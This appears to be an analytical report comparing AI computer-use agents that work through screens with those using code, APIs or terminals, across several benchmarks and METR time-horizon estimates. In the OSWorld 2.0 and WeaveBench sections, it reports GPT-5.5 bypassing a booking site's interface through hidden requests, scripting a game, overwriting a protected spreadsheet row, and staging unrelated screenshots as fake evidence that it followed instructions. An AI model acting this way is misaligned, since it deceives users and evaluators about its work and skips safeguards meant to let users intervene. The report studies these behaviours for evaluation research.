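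That is possible, since one command can replace many clicks but can also ruin a whole file. A simpler explanation is that many of the remaining failures don't depend on the number of steps. An agent that misreads an instruction, or doesn't realize that a task is impossible, will fail however few steps it takes. The calculation is rough because it treats all tasks as equally long. Still, halving the steps saved a lot of work without making success noticeably more likely, at least on tasks as short as OSWorld's.

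A screen-only agent's score is still some evidence of how well it uses a screen, because it has to read the screen to get anything done. Even when it types commands into a terminal window, it reads the output from an image. The experiment mainly undermines conclusions about screen use drawn from the scores of agents that can also run code, which is a good reason to keep the separate screen-only class in Yutori's copy of the leaderboard.

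### Coding agents and the official verifier

An earlier experiment shows how much scores depend on the judge. Bowen Wang (2026), in *Towards Universal Digital Agents*, installed two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, in the OSWorld-Verified environments. Wang gave them the task instructions but no special guidance for controlling a GUI, then reported their official and audited scores alongside the official scores of agents that worked by sight.

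| Model | Agent using the screen, official | Coding agent, official | Coding agent, audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

The coding agents scored 25 to 28 points below the agents that used the screen according to the official verifier, and 7 to 10 points below them after the audit. The second comparison favors the coding agents because Wang didn't audit the agents that used the screen, and the verifier presumably marked some of their successes as failures too. But an audit might not have raised their scores much, since Li and colleagues' judge passed GPT-5.5 with a screen on 77.3% of the tasks, close to its official 78.7%.

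Both experiments found that GPT-5.5 can do most of OSWorld through code, but their results differ on whether doing so lowers its score. Without a screen, it scored 79.1% in one and 71.8% in the other, even after the audit. The experiments differed in both harness and auditing, so it's hard to know which result is more accurate.

OSWorld's official verifier also seems to measure screen use more than its designers intended. It often checks whether a program is in a particular state, and an agent that reaches the user's goal by another route may leave the program in a different state. The verifier rejected at least a quarter of the coding agents' runs that the audit judged successful. If the audit was right, this part of the screen's apparent advantage comes from how OSWorld checks the work, and is weak evidence about whether an agent needs to see the screen to do it.

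### What the checkers miss

Faulty checks also affect agents that use the ordinary benchmark setup. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed the screenshots, reasoning and actions from every run. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

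The researchers found that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) should not have been counted as failures. In 16, the checker had rejected acceptable work, and in seven the task was broken. WebArena failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The sample included 57 OSWorld runs. The checker had wrongly rejected eight of them (14%), and two more involved a broken task. For Wang's coding agents, the audit changed at least 37% of official failures to passes. The two audits may have used different standards, and 57 runs is a small sample, but the size of the difference suggests that agents that work by issuing commands are more likely to have good work rejected.

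The raters often disagreed. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, the share each considered wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, though this set deliberately included the hardest cases. Without screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A judge who reads only the text log could therefore miss good work visible on the screen.

Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their study can't show how often checkers pass bad work, but the unchanged GIMP images show that it happens. A check of the final state can also miss harm done along the way, or an agent that ignored an instruction about which method to use.

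Of the 122 failures caused by the agent, only 17 were mainly errors in carrying out an action, and nine of those were clicks on the wrong place or control. The most common problem, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show no results. It could click the button, but it didn't respond to what the screen showed. These benchmarks therefore still test that part of screen use, even when few failures come from clicking in the wrong place.

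### OSWorld 2.0: the same credit by different routes

Agents can still choose between the screen and code on longer tasks. XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI studied how agents worked on OSWorld 2.0 and found that clicks made up 27.4% of the agents' actions and terminal commands 24.7%. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs or files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and about 37% on the GUI.

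| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on code, APIs or files | 78% | 37% |
| Runs that relied mainly on code, APIs or files | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Runs with substantial human-style GUI use | 26.9% | 80.6% |
| Runs with trouble reading or using the visible screen | 20.4% | 46.3% |
| Tasks completed | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Average partial score | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The two models earned the same average credit in very different ways, so their scores don't show that they were about equally good at operating a desktop. GPT-5.5 had trouble with the screen less than half as often as the other model, but it relied on the screen much less, so that doesn't mean its vision was better.

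GPT-5.5 itself read written reports of the runs and labeled how each agent had worked, and people then checked its labels. Each model attempted each task once. Opus used single actions in these runs, which explains why its completion rate is below the 18.2% it reached with batched actions. XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI treat these figures as a description of how the models worked, since a model's approach is hard to separate from its general ability.

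An agent that uses more code does not necessarily bypass the interface more often. Opus did more of its work on screen than GPT-5.5, but the researchers counted bypasses in 45 of its 108 runs, compared with 27 for GPT-5.5. Most of Opus's bypasses changed the computer's system settings or setup. GPT-5.5 was more likely to change a program's internal data directly or use a website's hidden functions.

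#### Booking a room without the buttons

In one of the published GPT-5.5 trajectories, the agent replaces the interaction that the task was meant to test. The user asks the agent to open a Paris hotel's booking page on a travel site and select a Deluxe Suite. The user will enter the personal details. This is one of the six tasks with moving elements, here a pop-up that covers part of the page.

The agent had repeated trouble with the pop-up and some unresponsive buttons. By step 53, it had started reading the website's code. It found the internal requests that the buttons normally send, and later sent them itself through the browser's existing session. It then wrote the address of the checkout page itself, with the hotel, room, dates and price filled in. At step 138 it declared the task finished, and the verifier gave it the maximum score.

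Removing the agent's terminal might not have prevented this, because the agent ran much of the code by typing it into the browser's address bar. Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up in its own run and continued to the checkout, and the researchers counted it as having handled the moving screen.

GPT-5.5 similarly added a script to the dinosaur game's page that played the game for it. It completed three of the six tasks with moving screens, and these two shortcuts probably account for two of those successes. It averaged 57.8% credit on the six tasks, compared with 36.1% for Opus, but this lead may mostly come from avoiding the moving screens rather than handling them better.

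### Is a shortcut a flaw or a success?

One argument for counting these runs as successes is that the user got the right room. Few employers would object if an employee found a quicker way to fill in a spreadsheet. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a test of general computer use, as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of GUI skill. Wang wants "universal digital agents" that move freely between commands, screens and files, and such an agent would be expected to use shortcuts like these.

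The shortcut may not work on a real booking site, where the company might protect its internal requests better than the researchers' copy did, or block an account that used them. An agent that couldn't manage the pop-up would then be stuck, despite its perfect score on this task.

XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI worry more about the limits an interface sets. Buttons and confirmation pages control what happens next and give the user a chance to step in. In this task the agent stopped before the personal details, so it arguably did what the user wanted. Skipping a page would be more dangerous if that page contained a cancellation fee or a final confirmation.

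A shortcut can also produce something that only resembles the requested work. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the contents of the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. In another task, it had to recreate an animation from a tutorial in presentation software, but it inserted a series of finished images instead of the editable objects the tutorial called for. A viewer might not notice the difference until they tried to edit the slideshow.

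Whether a shortcut is a problem depends on the purpose of the task. If the user only needs a result, such as an exported table or filled blank cells, any safe method that produces a correct file should pass. The same applies to the animation task, provided that the verifier checks for editable objects. A careful enough check of the finished work can catch a poor substitute without requiring the agent to click through the interface.

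For other tasks, the interaction itself matters. A company testing its checkout page wants to know whether a customer can get through it, and an agent that sends the internal requests directly hasn't tested that. One WeaveBench task required the agent to reorder a document using a particular panel in LibreOffice Writer and provide screenshots of the panel in use. GPT-5.5 rearranged the file with a script and staged screenshots of three unrelated dialog boxes. Even if the document was in the right order, the agent had ignored the instruction to use the panel and faked evidence that it had followed it.

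Dong and colleagues sensibly propose that a checker should test exactly what the task states. It should enforce a method if the instruction specifies one, and otherwise accept any valid solution. Full marks for the hotel booking are defensible under this rule, because the instruction didn't forbid the agent's route. But the run isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 can handle moving pop-ups. XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI account for this distinction in a separate analysis by labeling a difficulty "untested" if the agent never had to face it. They give the dinosaur game that label for GPT-5.5, although the model's raw score still includes the credit.

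Designers who want to test screen use itself could state the restriction in the instruction, but customers wouldn't normally say "book this room without reading the website's code." They could also remove the code tools, but screen-only agents have found ways around that. Or they could also run every task with an agent that can't see the screen and publish its score next to the main one. For OSWorld, the benefit of seeing the screen ranges from 28 points to slightly below zero, depending on the model, the harness and who judges the result. Designers would have to decide what counts as a pass before making this comparison.

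## How much the interface changes an agent's success

If human interfaces hold agents back, a model should pass more of the same tasks when it can work through code. At least six studies since 2024 have tested this, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, agents that called APIs passed twice as many tasks as agents that browsed. In another, the same model passed less than half as many tasks with commands as with a mouse and keyboard.

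### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing an OSWorld score with a Terminal-Bench score shows almost nothing about how screens and terminals affect success, because the tasks also differ. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested screen-only agents on 1,000 new tasks in 33 desktop applications. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model trained to use graphical interfaces, reportedly scored 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified but passed only 5.7% of the new tasks. GPT-5.4 dropped from 75.0% to 68.3%. Changing the tasks can therefore change a score by about 47 points even when the interface stays the same. No simple correction is possible, because the effect is far larger for some models than for others.

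A fair comparison changes the interface and keeps four other things the same:

- The goal. The instruction should describe the outcome. One that explains which menu to open helps only an agent that has menus.
- The starting state. Both agents need the same files, accounts and settings.
- The verifier. It has to accept a correct result reached by either route. Wei and colleagues found that programs inspecting an application's final state agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 runs, while a language model looking at screenshots agreed on 95. The gap was wider where agents worked heavily in a terminal, since much of the evidence never appeared on screen.
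- The model. Otherwise a better model can pass for a better interface.

The harness can't stay exactly the same, because an agent that clicks and an agent that types commands need different tools.

Even with all four fixed, the choice of tasks can determine the result in advance. Gu and colleagues put together 45 phone tasks that suit commands, and all three of their command-line agents beat all three GUI agents, in about half the steps. No GUI agent passed more than 11% of the tasks that spanned several apps. The command-line and GUI agents also ran on different models. The study is good evidence that some phone tasks suit commands, but 45 drawing tasks would presumably have produced the opposite ranking.

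### APIs on the WebArena sites

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on WebArena with three kinds of agent. A browsing agent, which read each page's accessibility tree and clicked elements by number, passed 14.8% of the tasks. An API agent, which wrote Python code to call the sites' APIs, passed 29.2%. A mixed agent that could do both passed 38.9%.

In one task, an agent must count the commits, or saved changes, that a user called SaptakS has made to a coding project. The browsing agent found the right list but had to scroll past everyone else's commits. It ran out of steps and answered zero. The API agent used three lines of code to request the list and count the matching entries.

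How much the API agent gained depended on the site. An endpoint is one kind of request that an API accepts:

| Site | Endpoints | API quality | Browsing | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | Good | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | Good | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | Fair | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop's back office | 556 | Fair | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 31 | Poor | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |

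The researchers assigned the quality ratings themselves. The number of endpoints matters less than whether they cover the tasks, since the agent did as well with the map's 53 as with GitLab's 988. The forum, which originally had 18 endpoints and no way to vote on a post, provides something close to an experiment. After Song and colleagues added 13 endpoints, the API agent's pass rate there rose from 9.4% to 18.9%.

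They also examined 100 tasks by hand and judged that half couldn't be done through the APIs alone. The agent passed 33 of the other 50. The sites' APIs therefore limited its overall score of 29.2% about as much as GPT-4o did.

The mixed agent scored 51.9% on the forum, far more than the other two agents' scores added together, so it must have passed many tasks that both of them failed. It may have done this by combining the API and the browser, as it did on a task in the shop's back office. The task was to delete all the negative reviews of one product, but the API had no endpoint for that, and browsing to the product took too many steps. The mixed agent looked up the product's address through the API and then deleted the reviews in the browser. But its prompt also included an instruction to check its API results in the browser, which the API agent's prompt did not, so some of its lead may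 come from the checking.

### Desktop programs with MCP tools or a shell

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the routes on 201 tasks in ten desktop applications, including VS Code and the 3D program Blender. All ten are open source, so the researchers could place checks inside the applications. For example, if the task is to stop a program at a certain line, the check detects when the debugger stops, however the agent got it to stop.

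Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 70.6% of the tasks with GUI tools, 53.2% with MCP tools and 75.1% with both. But the "GUI-only" agent could also run shell commands, so the test compared a GUI plus an unrestricted shell with a fixed list of functions.

Yan and colleagues attribute 48% of the MCP agent's failures, or about 23% of all tasks, to functions missing from the list. The agent passed about 69% of the remaining tasks, nearly the same as the GUI agent's pass rate on all tasks. This adjustment is rough, because the tasks with missing functions may have been harder or easier than the rest.

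Task length also made a difference. On tasks that take a person up to five GUI steps, the GUI agent passed 90.4% and the MCP agent 63.0%. On tasks of more than ten steps, the MCP agent passed 40.0% and the GUI agent 35.6%, a difference of only two tasks out of 45. The mixed agent passed 51.1% of these longer tasks. Misplaced cursors account for 5% of the GUI agent's failures, so clumsy clicking was probably not its main difficulty. Exceeding the five-minute limit per task accounts for 19%.

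Wei and colleagues gave their command-line agent much more freedom. They removed the applications whose tasks made little sense in a terminal, which left 343 tasks in 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% of these through the graphical interface. In Claude Code, where it could use prepared skills, shell commands and its own Python scripts, it passed 67.2%, or about 20 fewer tasks, but averaged 141 seconds per task instead of 622. GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% through the graphical interface, averaging 288 seconds per task.

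Wei and colleagues suggest that seeing the application helps an agent even on tasks that commands can handle. The wording of the tasks may also have helped the GUI agent. *GUI vs. CLI*, a later study by an overlapping team, describes OpenComputer's original instructions as step-by-step and oriented towards the GUI. The harness may also have overwritten some of the command-line agent's work by saving the open document before the check, as OSWorld's harness can.

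### Three ways into business software

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for the terminal. The researchers all work at ServiceNow, whose platform for managing company IT supplied 330 of their 729 tasks. The other tasks use GitLab and ERPNext, an open-source system for running a business.

The study compared three agents. The first had MCP tools from publicly available servers. The second worked in a browser, where it could read the accessibility tree, take screenshots and run JavaScript on the page. The third could use a shell freely, and did so almost entirely to send requests to the platforms' APIs.

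| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal | Browser cost per task | Terminal cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% | $3.29 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% | $3.97 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% | $0.43 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% | $0.69 | $0.09 |

Three of the four models succeeded about equally often in the browser and the terminal, but the terminal cost less. Weaker models did much worse in the browser. Gemma-4-31B passed 25.0% of the tasks in the browser and 46.1% in the terminal, and Qwen-3.6-27B passed 34.8% and 54.5%.

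The browser worked better on some tasks. For example, a ServiceNow administrator can temporarily act as another user with two clicks. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right request and the server returned a success response, but nothing changed, because ServiceNow tracks the switch through browser cookies. The agent failed all ten tasks of this kind.

An agent that could use both the browser and the terminal gained little from having the choice. With Sonnet 4.6 it passed 72.0% of the tasks, no better than with either one alone, and with Opus 4.6 it passed 81.4%. Sonnet passed 55 of the ServiceNow tasks only in the terminal and 51 only in the browser. Bechard and colleagues calculate that choosing the right one for every task would have raised the pass rate to 89.1%. Some of that gain is luck, since two runs of the same agent would also fail on somewhat different tasks.

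#### One general tool instead of 83 narrow ones

The MCP agents did poorly mostly because of their tools. Asked to order an iPad, the MCP agent found one in the company catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. The terminal agent made formatting mistakes and tried some wrong addresses, then corrected itself and placed the order.

MCP agents passed 56–69% of the ERPNext tasks and only 12–19% of the ServiceNow tasks. ERPNext's MCP server has only seven tools, but they can create, read and update almost any kind of record. ServiceNow's server has 83, yet 210 of the 330 tasks need something that none of them offers.

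To test this explanation, Bechard and colleagues first counted only the 444 tasks for which suitable tools existed on all three routes. The MCP agents' success rate rose to 52–60%, still 15 to 22 points below that of the terminal agents. A tool may exist but be too narrow. For instance, a tool that creates an incident report might accept only a few of the dozens of fields that the API accepts.

Second, they replaced the whole collection with a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API. The agent had no shell and no files. Sonnet's pass rate rose from 32.9% to 73.5% and Opus's from 39.2% to 79.2%. Both models did as well as they had with the terminal, and cost less per task than with any other interface. This is the clearest result in any of the six studies, because the model, the tasks and the verifier stayed the same and only the tools' access to the API changed. It suggests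 that the terminal helped because it gave the agent the whole API. Most of these tasks took only a few requests, and a shell would probably matter more on larger jobs, where an agent could update hundreds of records with one script.

Narrow tools don't always limit what an agent can do. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent used a tool to create a script on the server, then ran the script to reach data that no tool exposed.

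### Adding a fixed list of commands on OSWorld

*CUA-Universe* measures how much an agent gains when it can use commands as well as the screen. The researchers used 244 OSWorld tasks, leaving out those that involve the operating system or several applications. Each model attempted the tasks first with the screen alone and then with both the screen and commands. The task text, setup and official verifier stayed the same, except that the second version added a sentence giving the input file's location.

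Existing models gained between 0.8 and 3.3 points. GPT-5.5 went from 66.8% to 68.0%, a difference of three tasks. On the tasks it solved both ways, it took about 1.5 times as many steps with the screen alone.

The commands came from a fixed list for each application, and some lists are short. The list for LibreOffice Calc has ten commands, only one of which changes the contents of a cell. An agent limited to this list would have to fill gaps in a table one cell at a time. The small gain is therefore weak evidence of how much unrestricted use of code would help.

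The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,923 recordings of successful mixed work. It passed 23.4% of the tasks by screen and 40.2% with commands, a gain of 41 tasks. Much of this gain seems to come from practice with the same programs. A version trained only on applications that don't appear in OSWorld passed 27.4% with commands, just 3.2 points more than the untrained model.

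### The matched study of 440 tasks

*GUI vs. CLI*, from June 2026, is the most careful comparison of the two interfaces. Its 440 tasks cover 18 applications and 12 kinds of work. The researchers started with tasks from OpenComputer, choosing applications that CLI-Anything, an open-source project, had already packaged as sets of commands. They rewrote the instructions to describe only the outcome, removed tasks that made sense for only one interface, and added others where the selection favored one interface. Both agents received the same instructions and starting files, and the same verifier checked their results.

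The rules were stricter than in the other studies. The screen-only agent wasn't allowed to open a terminal or a scripting console, even by clicking. The command-line agent could use the shell to look at files and find commands, but it had to make every change through the skill layer. If no suitable command existed, it was supposed to declare the task infeasible. The researchers set these rules in the prompts, so the comparison depends on whether the agents followed them.

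The best screen-only agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 48.2%. This 11-point gap understates the effect of the interface, because the command-line side had the newer model. With the model held fixed, the gap is much larger:

| Model | Screen only | Original skill layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
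| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands, so the skill layer can't explain all of GPT-5.4's failures. GPT-5.5 may have been better at finding and combining commands, or it may have read the rules more loosely, but the pass rates don't show which.

#### Repairing the skill layer

To find out how much the commands contributed to the agent's failures, the researchers compared them with the verifier's checkpoints, the individual facts it can check about a finished file or setting. GPT-5.5 read the code for both and judged that only 37.6% of the checkpoints had a command that could reliably produce the required result. The agent could still pass 48.2% of the tasks because the 37.6% figure counts every checkpoint once, while the tasks use some checkpoints much more than others.

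GPT-5.5 then added or repaired commands until tests showed that they could satisfy every checkpoint, and updated the instructions for using them. People approved each stage. With the repaired skill layer, the command-line agent passed 69.3% of the tasks:

| Type of work | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.5, original commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
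| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
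| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Average time | 456 s | 188 s | 163 s |

The researchers call 69.3% an upper bound because the repair used information from the verifier. An ordinary developer writing commands for Audacity wouldn't know which details a test would check. GPT-5.5 never did these tasks by screen, so comparing 69.3% with 59.1% doesn't show that using commands works better than using the screen.

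Commands did well even in visual design, because many of those tasks concern structure, so the results by type of work don't divide neatly into visual and textual tasks. One design task is to draw a diagram of a computer cluster with 12 labelled shapes and at least nine connections. An agent using commands can name the shapes and say which ones to connect, while an agent using the screen has to place each shape, type each label and drag each line. The small declines after the repair, three tasks in documents and two in spreadsheets, may be chance. Web tasks are a clearer exception, since the repair made no difference there and the screen-only agent passed more than twice as many.

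#### How each side fails

The researchers examined 80 failures from the best agent on each side and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 93.8% of the command-line failures to the skill layer, where a command was either missing or didn't work as documented. In one case, the agent had to change the labels of four objects in FreeCAD, a 3D design program. The command was built for its own file format and crashed on FreeCAD's, and the agent had no permitted way to continue.

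The 93.8% of failures attributed to a missing command probably overstates how many better commands could fix. If the missing command had been the only obstacle in those failures, supplying every one would have raised the pass rate to about 97%. The pass rate reached 69.3%, and about 135 of the 228 failures remained. In many tasks, the missing command must have been the first of several problems.

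The screen-only agent carried out the procedure incorrectly in 61.3% of its failures and couldn't find the right menu or setting in the other 38.7%. In one failure, it added three labels to a recording in Audacity, saved the project, opened the export dialog and declared the task finished, although the exported file didn't exist. In another, it ran out of steps with most of a four-page diagram incomplete, while every command-line agent completed the same diagram.

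#### Defaults and order of work

A graphical program makes many small decisions for its user. A menu shows which operations exist. A dialog lists the settings an operation needs, usually with sensible values filled in, and the program names new objects itself. An agent that works through commands may have to supply all of this.

In another FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere with a radius of 15 mm and change its label to "Planet". In the GUI, FreeCAD gives a new sphere the internal name "Sphere", and changing the label doesn't change that name. The command-line agent created an object whose internal name was "Planet". The verifier looked for an object named "Sphere" and found none, so every check on the sphere failed. This is arguably a fault in the test, because the instruction favored neither interface and never mentioned the internal name, but the verifier relied on the GUI's default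 name.

Settings can cause the same problem. One task was to change Audacity's default sample format, which determines how precisely it stores sound, and the skill layer had no command for this. The agent instead changed a plausible entry in the settings, but Audacity keeps this preference under a different name. In the GUI, the agent could have chosen the format from a labelled menu.

The GUI also guides the order of work. To mark chapters in an audiobook, the screen-only agents created a label track, typed the four titles and saved the project, much as a person would. Every command-line agent failed. The commands available to them didn't reliably produce a label track that the verifier could find in the saved project.

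The researchers tested whether screen-only agents would do better with more guidance by adding step-by-step directions to 176 tasks, such as which menu to open and when to confirm a dialog. GPT-5.4's pass rate barely changed, from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one extra task, but its average time fell by about a fifth. The directions apparently reduced searching without addressing the reasons it failed. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most screen failures were failures of procedure, unless the agent could usually work out the steps itself but lost track of which step it was on.

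### Free shells, skill layers and MCP tools

The results look less contradictory when sorted by what the agent had in place of the GUI. Where a study tested several models, the table uses one that appears on both sides, except in the last row:

| Study | Tasks | Model | Human interface | Programmatic interface | Human only | Programmatic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 812 | GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | Free code, sites' APIs | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
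| Yan and colleagues | 201 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screen and shell | MCP tools | 70.6% | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | 343 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Screen | Free shell and skills | 73.0% | 67.2% | – |
| Bechard and colleagues | 729 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | Free shell | 72.2% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Same | 729 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | MCP tools | 72.2% | 32.9% | – |
| Same | 729 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | One general API tool | 72.2% | 73.5% | – |
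| *CUA-Universe* | 244 | GPT-5.5 | Screen | Fixed commands | 66.8% | – | 68.0% |
| *GUI vs. CLI* | 440 | GPT-5.4 | Screen | Skill layer | 59.1% | 24.3% | – |
| Same, repaired | 440 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Screen | Repaired skill layer | 59.1% | 69.3% | – |

Agents limited to functions prepared for them scored 17 to 39 points lower than agents using a human interface. Agents that could write any script or send any request scored at most six points lower, and some scored higher. Li and colleagues' re-run of OSWorld without a screen fits the second group because its agent could use code freely and scored slightly higher than with the human interface.

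The two studies that share tasks support this explanation. Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% of tasks by screen in OpenComputer and 49.1% in the matched study, so the matched tasks were evidently harder or less clearly explained. Its command-line pass rate fell much further, from 67.2% to 25.2%. The additional drop of about 18 points is a rough estimate of how much giving up its own scripts lowered the agent's pass rate, because the two sets of tasks overlap but are not identical.

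GPT-4o's poor browsing also helps explain the 2024 result. The model did better with APIs even though they couldn't handle half of the tasks. On the GitLab tasks, it passed 12.8% by browsing and 43.9% by API. On GitLab tasks that Bechard and colleagues adapted from the same benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 passed 82.9% in the browser and 76.5% in the terminal, and the other three large models also did better in the browser. The tasks and checks aren't quite the same, but a change this large must come mostly from better models.

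Commands save time and money more reliably than they raise the pass rate. In the business study, using the terminal cost between about a half and an eighth as much as using the browser, and in OpenComputer the same model finished in under a quarter of the time when it used commands. Song and colleagues' API agent was the exception. It cost about $1.20 per task, compared with $0.10 for browsing, because its prompts had to describe hundreds of endpoints. Newer models seem to need less documentation. In Bechard and colleagues' terminal tests, Sonnet 4.6 passed 71.8% of the tasks with the platforms' documentation and 72.7% without it.

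## What failures on these tests say about wider ability

A strong model that can use code freely now passes about as many tasks without a screen as with one, so some of the tasks it fails must be hard for reasons other than the interface. The cause of a failure matters to anyone who uses the scores to judge AI progress. An agent may miss buttons and still be excellent at other work, but if it forgets its instructions, it will probably forget them there too.

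### METR's comparison across fields

In 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models' abilities, tracked progress on software and research tasks using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. That July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to other fields, including mathematics, driving and computer use.

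METR mostly reused published scores from nine existing benchmarks. Its method assumes that tasks get harder for an agent as they take people longer. Suppose *h* is the agent's time horizon and *t* is the time a task takes a person. Leaving aside a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, the formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's own tasks, β averaged about 0.6, so the factor is about 1.8.

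For some benchmarks, METR had results on individual tasks, or on easy and hard groups of tasks, and could estimate both the horizon *h* and β. For OSWorld it had only overall scores, so it assumed that β was 0.6 and searched for the *h* that would produce each agent's score. METR took the human times from OSWorld's demonstrations and divided them by the students' success rate, which lengthens the median task from 112 seconds to about 155.

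In March 2025 the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics and programming. Their horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were about 50 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is consistent with the fiftyfold gap, since 5.6 doublings at four months each take just under two years.

The assumed slope matters more for some scores than for others. The table applies the formula to three OSWorld scores, treating every task as if it had the median length:

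| Agent | Score | Horizon if β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, spring 2025 | 42.5% | 1.3 min | 1.8 min | 2.2 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without code | 67.1% | 13 min | 5.9 min | 3.9 min |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 86.0% | 171 min | 21 min | 7.4 min |

The slope hardly affects the estimated horizon when the success rate is near 50%, so about two minutes is a fairly safe estimate for early 2025. At a success rate of 86%, the estimate could be seven minutes or nearly three hours, depending on the slope.

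Epoch AI pointed to the same contrast in 2025. Models that could do hour-long software tasks half the time scored a little over 40% on desktop tasks that took people about two minutes. Epoch AI also noted that computers of the early 1990s would have had a time horizon of hours or days of human work if measured on chess. A time horizon in one field is therefore a poor guide to ability in another, whether the horizon is short or long.

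### Missed clicks and the WebArena problem

METR suggested poor tooling as one explanation for the lag, writing that 75% of failed OSWorld examples were due to inaccurate mouse clicks. Xie and colleagues found only that those attempts contained inaccurate clicks, which may not have caused the failures. Their finding was also about GPT-4V, an old model by March 2025.

Results on WebArena make it harder to attribute agents' short time horizons to inaccurate clicks. Agents on WebArena can click a button by giving its number, so they don't need to aim, but their time horizons were still very short. METR acknowledged that inaccurate clicks might not account for this.

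An interface can still hold an agent back when the agent receives it as text and doesn't have to aim its clicks. Song and colleagues' browsing agent worked this way, and the same model passed twice as many WebArena tasks when it used APIs.

Later results suggest that the failures were due more to the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better than GPT-4o when each used a browser for much the same GitLab tasks. Either the newer model was better at planning in general, or its developers had trained it on a lot of browsing, and the scores don't show which.

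### The gap since 2025

In January 2026, one of the original time horizon study's main authors listed its limitations in a post on METR's website. The post repeats that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use and gives "poor perception" as an example of why. It reports no new measurements of computer use, so attributing the gap to perception instead of tooling is a change of interpretation.

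The size of the gap passes a rough check. The post puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on software tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 49 times the roughly six minutes that its OSWorld score corresponds to in the table above. But METR's error range for the software figure runs from under two hours to more than 20 hours, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 200.

OSWorld scores are now too high for this method, but OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks. If every task took the median 1.6 hours, Claude Opus 5's completion rate of 44.3% would imply a horizon of about 75 minutes, and the 31.4% rate of its other entry would imply about 40 minutes. The horizon was under two minutes in spring 2025, so it has doubled about every three months by the higher estimate, or about every four by the lower. METR was therefore probably right that computer use was improving about as fast as other fields.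 Some of the growth must come from scripting, since agents do much of their work on OSWorld 2.0 in code.

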